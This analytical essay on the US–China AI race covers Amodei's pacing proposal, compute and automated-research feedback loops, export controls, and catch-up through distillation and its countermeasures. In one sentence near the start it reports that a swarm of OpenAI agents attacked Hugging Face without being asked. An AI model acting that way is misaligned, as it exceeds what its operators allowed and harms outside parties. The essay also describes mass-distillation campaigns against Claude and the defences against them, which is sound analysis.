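*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a more ambitious use of a lead, to give AI companies room to slow down. One reason to do so is that AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. Another is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

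The plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic has promised to do whether or not others follow. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify the other side's compliance.

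Amodei argues that until there is such an agreement, democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, because Chinese projects that kept going would otherwise overtake them. He therefore wants to keep the lead "as large as possible" (quoted in Qian).

If China keeps up its pace, American companies can delay their progress by no more than their current lead before China catches up, however they spread the slowdown. Suppose the lead is seven months. If the companies stop work completely, China draws level after seven months. If they continue at half speed, China needs 14 months, but American AI is then still only seven months behind where it would have been at full speed.

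The relevant lead here is the time China would need to reach the present American level. The table's forecast was 11 months, with a range of 9 to 14, and most backward-looking estimates are shorter. Amodei's extra year or two would use up this whole lead and probably more, unless China slowed down too. China might slow down somewhat even without an agreement if its progress depends on learning from American models.

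Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy organisation GovAI, doubts that a larger lead would make the United States willing to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard several people say that the country needed to be further ahead before it could feel comfortable slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian concludes from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", which would mean that no lead is large enough for the slowdown to begin.

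Qian thinks that fear explains this better than test results do. Chinese models have consistently trailed, but many Americans suspect that China has some other advantage that will soon show. Qian considers several candidates and finds them weak:

- China trains many AI researchers, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
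- China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and extra power cannot make up for a shortage of advanced chips.
- China's government treats data as a strategic asset, but only about 1.1 per cent of web content is in Chinese, and laboratories in both countries train mostly on the same Western internet.

These points support Qian's view that the United States could slow down for a while without quickly losing its lead in capability. They are less reassuring about the spread of cheap Chinese models around the world, which could happen even if China stayed several months behind.

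In a policy paper, Anthropic calls for the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. That would be just long enough for the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, and it is about two to three times the average lead that Epoch has measured. But reaching this target would not oblige any company to slow down.

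## How a lead in chips and algorithms can feed on itself

The second premise of the winner-takes-all argument is that a lead helps a country improve faster than its rivals, so the lead grows. The American lead over China has not clearly grown this way, but people who expect it to can cite two feedback loops. In the compute loop, revenue from computing power pays for more computing power. In the research loop, AI models do the research that produces better AI models.

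### The compute loop

A company with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments. Some of those experiments lead to better training methods, which improve the models further. Better models attract customers and investors, and the company spends their money on more chips. Anthropic argues that clever algorithms cannot replace compute in this process, because researchers need compute to discover them.

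Whether the loop widens a lead depends on how steeply revenue rises with compute. Suppose a country's AI revenue is proportional to its compute raised to the power θ, and that it spends all this revenue on its next round of chips. Then

next compute ratio = (present compute ratio)^θ

If country A has seven times country B's compute and θ is 1, the ratio of their compute stays at 7. With θ = 1.1 it reaches 13 after three rounds, and with θ = 0.8 it falls to 2.7. θ would be above 1 if most customers chose the best model, and below 1 if each extra chip improved a model less than the last and customers settled for cheaper ones.

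But revenue pays for only part of the chips. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* examines the accounts of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Compute made up more than half of each company's costs, and each company spent two to three times its revenue. Investors covered the difference, so the loop can stall if they stop funding the companies, even while the models are improving. A government can keep it going by providing the money instead.

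This feedback loop can also run into physical limits. In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) expect a country's AI growth to follow an S-shaped curve as it runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled staff. These take different lengths of time to supply, so a country with plenty of chips may have to wait for the power to run them. Their model is purely qualitative and gives no dates.

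Individual companies may reach a limit sooner. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the chip market for a few years by using a larger share of the world's chips. After that, growing at the same pace would require an economic transformation.

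### How much compute each country has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The world's AI compute is equivalent to about 20 million H100s, chips that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter. All Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling.

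Smuggling may explain much of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent, because the ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that smuggled chips amounted to 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of all the compute in China.

Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The figures come from Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire multiplied the performance of each company's planned chips, as published by the company, by the number it might make. His estimates assume that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, which he considered very generous. With half as many chips, Huawei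 would produce under 3 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1 per cent in 2027.

Anthropic thus presented McGuire's upper limit as a forecast, but the generous assumption behind it has held up rather well. McGuire assumed that Huawei would produce 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch AI later arrived at the same number. For 2026, Epoch expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei and 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also about seven times as powerful on paper, so the totals are 0.88 million H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's share is therefore a little under 4 per cent after all.

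Huawei's immediate problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks before American restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will probably make 1.5 million chips this year, but only about 240,000 of them use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Under optimistic assumptions about new Chinese memory factories, Huawei might produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, still less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

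Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. Bandwidth often matters more than raw computing power when a chip is running a model for users. By this measure, Huawei's output rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028, even if Huawei uses only Chinese memory.

Huawei's output as a share of Nvidia's mainly shows how little compute China could have if it depended on Huawei. It doesn't measure China's compute relative to America's, because Nvidia sells chips all over the world, Google and Amazon design their own, and several other Chinese companies make AI chips too.

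Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion. Its capacity is about 7 per cent of that of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Epoch expects Horinger to grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, still only about an eighth of Colossus 2's current capacity.

Revenue is about as unequal as compute. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China if chips are counted by location, and fourteen times as much if they are counted by owner, so a tenfold advantage in revenue would fit a θ close to 1. But this comparison sets a few companies' revenue against whole countries' chips at one moment, so it cannot rule out a somewhat higher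 or lower value.

### What American export controls restrict

Much of this gap comes from export controls and would exist without any compounding. In October 2022 the United States banned the sale to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. It also stops Chinese designers from having advanced AI chips made abroad, chiefly by TSMC in Taiwan, which makes Nvidia's chips. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of the machines that Chinese factories would need to make such chips.

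American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. McGuire thinks this is mainly because the Chinese companies cannot get enough chips. If so, the controls interrupt the compute loop by limiting how many chips Chinese companies can buy, and more revenue would not help them much.

The rules on finished chips have changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the American government began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The H200 is far more powerful than any chip China could legally buy before. The conditions included a 25 per cent tariff and a cap on exports at half the quantity sold to American customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

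China then imposed its own import restrictions to encourage its companies to buy domestic chips. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. An H200 has roughly the raw computing power of an H100, so together these chips had about two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's expected output for the year. On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping chips of this generation to China, after sales of $2.4 billion in the previous quarter. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

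Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that the export rules did not cover computing power supplied as a service. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, largely because data centres there served Chinese customers. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in South-East Asia.

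Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to end this. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs an American licence if the data centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Sites that work together as a single pool count as one data centre. If the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the rule presumes the supplier knew they were Chinese. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates now need a licence too, with exceptions for certain American-linked or pre-approved companies. The rule also exempts data centres that provide Chinese customers only with systems for recommending products or content.

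VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at only about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, whereas companies need tens of thousands to train a frontier model. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security and threatened countermeasures. Nobody yet knows how well the rule works, because Chinese companies trained all their models in the 2026 comparisons before it took effect.

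### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

China is less far behind than its compute alone would suggest. McGuire reports that the compute behind the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 4.2 a year since 2018. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute would be training the models that the leader trained about 16 months earlier, and a country with a fourteenth would be about 22 months behind. Most measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind. The estimates based on compute are rough, because a country can concentrate its chips in a few companies, but they are at least twice the measured gap.

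Efficient training explains part of the difference. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours on full H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed at a similar level. These figures exclude both companies' earlier experiments.

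DeepSeek's efficiency gives it less of a lasting advantage because it published its methods, and American companies can apply them to many more chips. Anthropic makes this argument in its reply, describing better algorithms as a multiplier of compute. McGuire points out that a year later, DeepSeek itself named access to compute as its biggest constraint. Chinese companies have also used smuggled and rented chips and learned from American models, and the United States is now trying to stop all three practices.

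China's share of the world's compute has fallen, yet Chinese models have not clearly fallen further behind. This is harder to explain if the compute loop is strong. The effect may be delayed, since companies need time to install new chips and train models on them. In that case, the gap in models should widen in 2027. If it does not, either compute matters less than Anthropic thinks or Chinese companies have found other ways around the shortage.

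Huawei's chips are one such way, at least for running models. The company expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the newest Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia to run its models, Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) reports. That is half the number of these chips that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and each has about half the computing power of an H100.

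Training new models on Chinese chips is harder. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a single training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans systems of 8,192 chips for late 2026 and 15,488 for late 2027, while Nvidia's standard system has 72. However, data may have to travel through congested parts of such a large network, which can leave chips idle.

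Epoch AI describes how China could develop a feedback loop of its own. Nvidia's software is good partly because the leading AI companies use it for demanding work and report its faults. Export controls push Chinese laboratories towards Huawei, which can benefit from the same kind of feedback. As Huawei's software and chips improved, the laboratories would build better models on them and find more faults for Huawei to fix. This loop shows little sign of accelerating so far. Huawei's software is still years behind, and Chinese laboratories use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

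### The research loop

The research loop needs no new chips. Let A stand for the quality of AI software at fixed compute, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work. A standard model from the economics of innovation is

growth rate of A = c · E^λ · A^(−β)

Here E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. With λ = 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the pace, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β measures how much harder each further gain becomes. With β = 0.5, the same team makes progress half as fast once the software is four times as good.

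While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing E with A gives

growth rate of A = c · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each improvement speeds up the next. If β is larger, progress continues but slows down. The table shows both cases for software whose first doubling takes six months.

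| λ − β | First doubling | Sixth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.7 months | 2.9 years |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| −0.2 | 6 months | 12 months | 21 months | 10 years |

Researchers usually report the ratio r = λ/β, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. The loop accelerates if r is above 1. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI put r at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch's estimate for computer vision is about 1.4. Tom Davidson of Forethought adjusts the computer vision figure for the ways fully automated research would differ, and his best guess for AI software in general is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

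At r = 1.2 the acceleration may be gentle. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, for instance, each doubling takes only 7 per cent less time than the last. The range is also wide enough to include both a rapid take-off and a quick fade. This is partly because, in the historical data, compute grew along with the number of researchers in these fields, so it is hard to tell which of them produced the gains.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden use such estimates to forecast about a 60 per cent chance that full automation of AI research would produce more than three years of progress in less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would produce more than ten. The forecast includes the effect of the sudden jump in research effort when AI replaces people. That jump speeds up progress even if λ is below β, but the extra speed then wears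 off.

### Too few chips for the experiments

The main objection to the research loop is that researchers have to test their ideas as well as think of them, and testing means training models, which takes chips. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips as a thousand human researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips to be free.

How much this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with the formula

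E = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where K is compute for experiments, L is the work of researchers, and both start at 1. When ρ is below zero, neither can fully replace the other. Even with unlimited researchers, effort then cannot grow by more than a factor of 2^(1/|ρ|) if compute stays the same. With ρ = −1 the limit is 2, with ρ = −0.4 it is 5.7, and with ρ = −0.2 it is 32. A factor of 2 would hardly count as an explosion, while a factor of 32 could pack many years of progress into one.

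Nobody has a reliable value for ρ. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated it from data on four leading AI companies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their basic model, more researchers can easily make up for less compute. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they can hardly do so at all. The data support both models, so the dispute is about whether small experiments show what will work at full scale.

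Davidson thinks they often do. AI companies' largest models have grown faster than their total compute, so they can run fewer full-scale experiments, but their algorithms have kept improving. Better software also reduces the compute needed for an experiment of a given size. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AI researchers to choose their experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them on bugs.

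If the need to run experiments slows research, a software lead is less likely to keep growing by itself, but the country with seven times the chips can run seven times as many experiments. A shortage of compute therefore weakens the research loop and makes the American advantage in the compute loop more valuable.

### How much of the research AI does now

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's contribution.

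Claude's share of the work also differs from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26 per cent of the work instantly, and people took as long as before over the other 74 per cent, research would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast as before. So either Claude also helps a good deal with the work that people lead, or some of the acceleration has other causes.

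OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so they can clearly take over many small pieces of research. The figure covers tasks that staff chose to hand over, and it leaves out the time people spend checking results and repairing failures. It is also little evidence of whether an agent could decide what a laboratory should study for the next six months, which may be what limits progress once the small tasks take little effort.

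The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, updated its forecasts in November 2026. All the authors expected AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development down a lot. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at a single laboratory. That estimate is weak evidence about whether laboratories in other countries would get the same benefit, or how soon.

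None of these figures measures λ or β. Even if AI did nearly all AI research in 2027, the research loop could still fade if each improvement were harder to find than the last. To settle whether λ is larger than β, a company would have to publish its monthly research effort and how much its software improves at fixed compute. If the doubling times kept shrinking while its stock of chips stayed the same, λ would be larger than β.

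### What a spurt does to a lead of months

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner imagined hundreds of millions of AI researchers running in a leading country's data centres. He thought they might make a decade of progress in algorithms in a year or less. A lead of only months could then be decisive, because the leader would have gone through most of a technological revolution before its rival began.

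The arithmetic supports the first part of this argument. Aschenbrenner assumes that algorithms ordinarily become about three times as efficient every year, which compounds to a factor of 100,000 over ten years. Suppose the leader makes ten years of this progress in one year and then returns to the ordinary pace. The follower does the same seven months later.

| Months after the leader's spurt begins | Leader's software quality divided by follower's |
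|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 62 |
| 7 to 12 | about 800 |
| 15 | 62 |
| 19 | 2 |

For about eleven months the leader's software is more than 60 times as good as the follower's. Then the follower completes its own spurt, and the lead returns to its original size. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader therefore has to use those eleven months to do something that the follower cannot undo when it catches up, such as disarming the follower or shutting down its AI programme.

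This reply to Aschenbrenner depends on the spurt ending. Nobody knows when that would happen, but software cannot become infinitely efficient, and a shortage of experiments could stop the spurt well before software reaches its limit. If Davidson and Houlden are right, a smaller spurt is also more likely than one that fits a decade of progress into a year. If three years of progress took one year, a seven-month lead would be worth at most 21 months of ordinary progress, which is a large lead but far less than a decade.

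The table assumes that both countries have the same number of chips. This favors the follower, because the number of AI researchers a country can run depends on its compute as well as its software. With a seventh of the leader's compute and λ = 0.5, the follower would progress 2.6 times more slowly at every level of software quality. Its spurt would take more than two and a half years, and it would catch up more than three years after the leader's spurt began, rather than 19 months after. The follower could shorten this delay by copying the leader's methods, which would spare it most of the research.

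## How followers catch up

A follower that copies the leader's methods can skip most of the research behind them. The third premise of the winner-takes-all argument is that followers cannot copy fast enough to keep up. So far Chinese companies have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier with a seventh of the compute or less, and copying is one of the main reasons. In 2026 American companies and the American government began trying hard to stop the copying.

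### The channels

Published research is the oldest channel. Companies and universities describe new methods in papers, and anyone with enough chips can try them. Even a bare announcement helps, because it shows rivals that something is possible and worth paying for. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team nearly reproduced it within seven months, with little public information. But American companies read Chinese papers too, so this channel helps both sides.

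A company can take a finished open-weight model, study it, train it further and sell it without paying for the original training. A leak has much the same effect. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, developers built a family of models on it, according to Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Most of the best open-weight models are now Chinese, so much of the technology shared this way passes from China to the United States.

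The cost of training a model to a given level of capability also falls quickly. Abiri reports that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. A follower can therefore match the leader's earlier models for far less than the leader paid. But training also gets cheaper for the leader, which can spend the savings on more advanced models, so falling costs help followers keep competing without necessarily narrowing the gap.

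Researchers who change employers take their know-how with them, including details that seldom appear in papers, such as which experiments failed. Contracts can protect particular secrets but not general skill. Abiri notes that 47 per cent of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China. But most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The movement of researchers therefore probably helps the United States more than China.

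Espionage can give followers information that was never published. In 2023 an intruder stole details of OpenAI's internal work on AI. A thief who copied a model's parameters would have a complete model, ready to run. Known cases are a poor guide to how often such theft happens, because successful spies keep quiet and their victims may not notice.

Distillation originally meant training a weaker model to match the probabilities that a stronger one gave to every possible next word. Outsiders usually see only the text that a closed model writes, so they train on that instead, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. American officials worry most about this way of catching up, and they trace its use in China to the time of DeepSeek's R1.

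### DeepSeek-R1 and the $6 million figure

In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models, DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek also published R1's parameters and a paper on how it had trained the model. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, as investors wondered whether AI companies would need so many chips.

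*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1 from V3, a general model it had published a month earlier. DeepSeek first made a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. So for R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning. Next it picked out good answers and trained the model on them and on ordinary writing. A second round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to cause harm.

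Newspapers reported that all this had cost about $6 million. The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which multiplies 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It covers V3's final training but not R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's additional training at $294,000.

DeepSeek itself pointed out that the $5.576 million excluded earlier research and experiments, which can be expensive. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an American open model, gives an example from the stage after the main training. The developers tried four values of a single setting, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, for a total of about 37,000 chip-hours. The V3 total includes only 5,000 chip-hours for all of DeepSeek's work at that stage.

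The figure also excludes salaries and assumes that DeepSeek could rent chips by the hour, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 chips. If each had cost $30,000, the chips alone would have come to about $61 million.

DeepSeek's reported price for training V3 is believable for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies a standard formula to V3's size and training data and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. But it was a mistake to treat the price of one successful run as the price of catching up. DeepSeek still saved a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although its figure for o1 is little better than a guess.

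### The accusations of 2026

Within weeks of R1's release, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, reports much larger numbers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
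|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The periods differ, so the totals understate DeepSeek's activity. Its daily average of about 860,000 exchanges was second only to Alibaba's 1.6 million.

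Anthropic does not serve China, but it says Chinese AI companies reached Claude through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment details. It also says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved exchanges for training. Some of those requests contained confidential data from Chinese companies and police projects. China has opened investigations into both firms, according to NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* (2026).

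On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' AI development and called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data obtained this way.

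Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about half a year after R1. DeepSeek may have used such models to train later versions of R1 and V3, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which shook the stock market when it was released.

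China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and that distillation was a common, neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also accused the United States of double standards, since American companies had distilled Chinese models. In the fuller text in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry complained that American AI companies abuse their market power by restricting who may use their products and where. The ministry offered talks and threatened countermeasures. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Business Times' *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

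The ministry is right that Americans also use distillation. Thinking Machines, an American company, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to the investment firm Sequoia Capital. But this was legal because Kimi K2.5 is an open model, while OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models. The ministry's general defence of distillation also does not address the allegations about false identities and stolen payment details.

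### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a company match broad frontier abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. One limit is the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, an American mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. A company still needs many chips to make good use of what it copies.

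Nathan Lambert, who has worked on the Olmo models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation is becoming less important. He thinks copied answers are most useful for getting a model started in a new subject. The developer must then do much more training, mostly reinforcement learning on its own problems. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher. Lambert doubts that Claude Fable 5 had any effect on Kimi K3, because the two came out too close together. The three agencies, however, assert that Moonshot used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3.

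Others draw the opposite conclusion from the growth of reinforcement learning. American companies now use more than half of their compute for it and related techniques, up from 5% in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. As this trial and error takes more compute, rivals save more compute by copying what the models learned (distillation). Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington estimates that China's lag, which the article puts at three to six months, could almost double without distillation.

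Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, told staff in July that the company would not distil other companies' models, because doing so would make it hard ever to overtake them. He acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. This suggests that distillation still helps, although one company's difficulties can have many causes.

### The defences

Anthropic now uses software to recognise attempts at distillation, blocks the requests and bans the accounts. It can require users it suspects to prove their identity. Claude also shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the answers less useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies suggest giving suspected copiers altered answers or a weaker model without telling them. A company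 that suspected the wrong people would then give honest customers worse answers.

Anthropic says its recent measures have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, although the effect may not last. The measures could cost Anthropic 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue, according to Hindustan Times.

Even a 99 per cent cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million exchanges in three months. Lambert puts a typical set of such training examples at around a million. The volume may therefore matter less than whether rivals can still see the full reasoning, because Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without it.

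### The Nelson-Phelps model

In 1966 the economists Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps described catching up with a short equation. They wanted to explain how education helps an economy grow, and argued that educated people adopt new techniques sooner. Let T be the level of the frontier, which grows at rate g, and F the level of the follower. Then

yearly growth of F = φ(T − F)

where φ measures how quickly the follower absorbs what the leader knows. With φ = 1 a year, a follower would close 63 per cent of the gap in a year if the frontier stood still. When the frontier moves, a follower that drops back has more to copy and speeds up, until it grows at the same percentage rate as the leader. In this steady state gF = φ(T − F), which gives

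T/F = 1 + g/φ

The time lead L is how long the frontier takes to grow by that factor, so

L = ln(1 + g/φ) / g

With φ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Growth rate g | Frontier doubles every | Capability ratio | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 1.7 | 9.1 months |
| 2.1 | 4 months | 3.1 | 6.5 months |
| 7 | 1.2 months | 8 | 3.6 months |

Faster progress can thus widen the capability gap between countries even as the follower's lag in months shrinks. If China's lag fell from nine months to six and a half while US models went from 1.7 to 3.1 times as capable as China's, people in Washington might wrongly conclude that the United States was losing its advantage.

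Even though the follower in the model does no research of its own, the ratio between leader and follower settles at a fixed value unless g keeps rising or φ falls. But the follower never overtakes the leader, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Zhang also worried that a follower could not overtake, and some experts compare Chinese AI to a water-skier behind an American speedboat.

If the comparison is right, a slowdown would erode the United States' lead more slowly than the size of that lead in months suggests. Suppose the leader is 3.1 times as capable as the follower and stops completely. If the follower kept up its old pace, it would draw level after six and a half months. In the Nelson-Phelps model, it would reach only 60 per cent of the leader's level by then, and 75 per cent after a year.

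### Does φ stay constant?

The measured lag allows a rough test of whether φ has changed. When METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months, an average lag of seven months implied a φ of about 1.2. If φ stayed at that level when the doubling time fell to four months, the lag should have shrunk to 5.8 months. If the lag instead stayed at seven months, φ fell to about 0.9. Most estimates of the lag for 2026 are between four and eight months, a range that includes both values, so they don't show whether φ fell.

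A better reason to doubt the equation when progress is very fast is that training takes time. According to Epoch AI, a company that learned a rival's method today would still need perhaps three months to train a new model with it. However freely information flows, that delay would leave the follower behind by a factor of 1.7 if the frontier doubles every four months, and by a factor of 8 if it doubles every month. Very fast progress would therefore favour the leader more than the table suggests.

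φ also depends on what both sides do. Mass distillation raises it, and American defences aim to lower it. If φ fell from 1 to 0.1 while the frontier doubled every four months, the ratio would settle at 22 and the lag at about 18 months.

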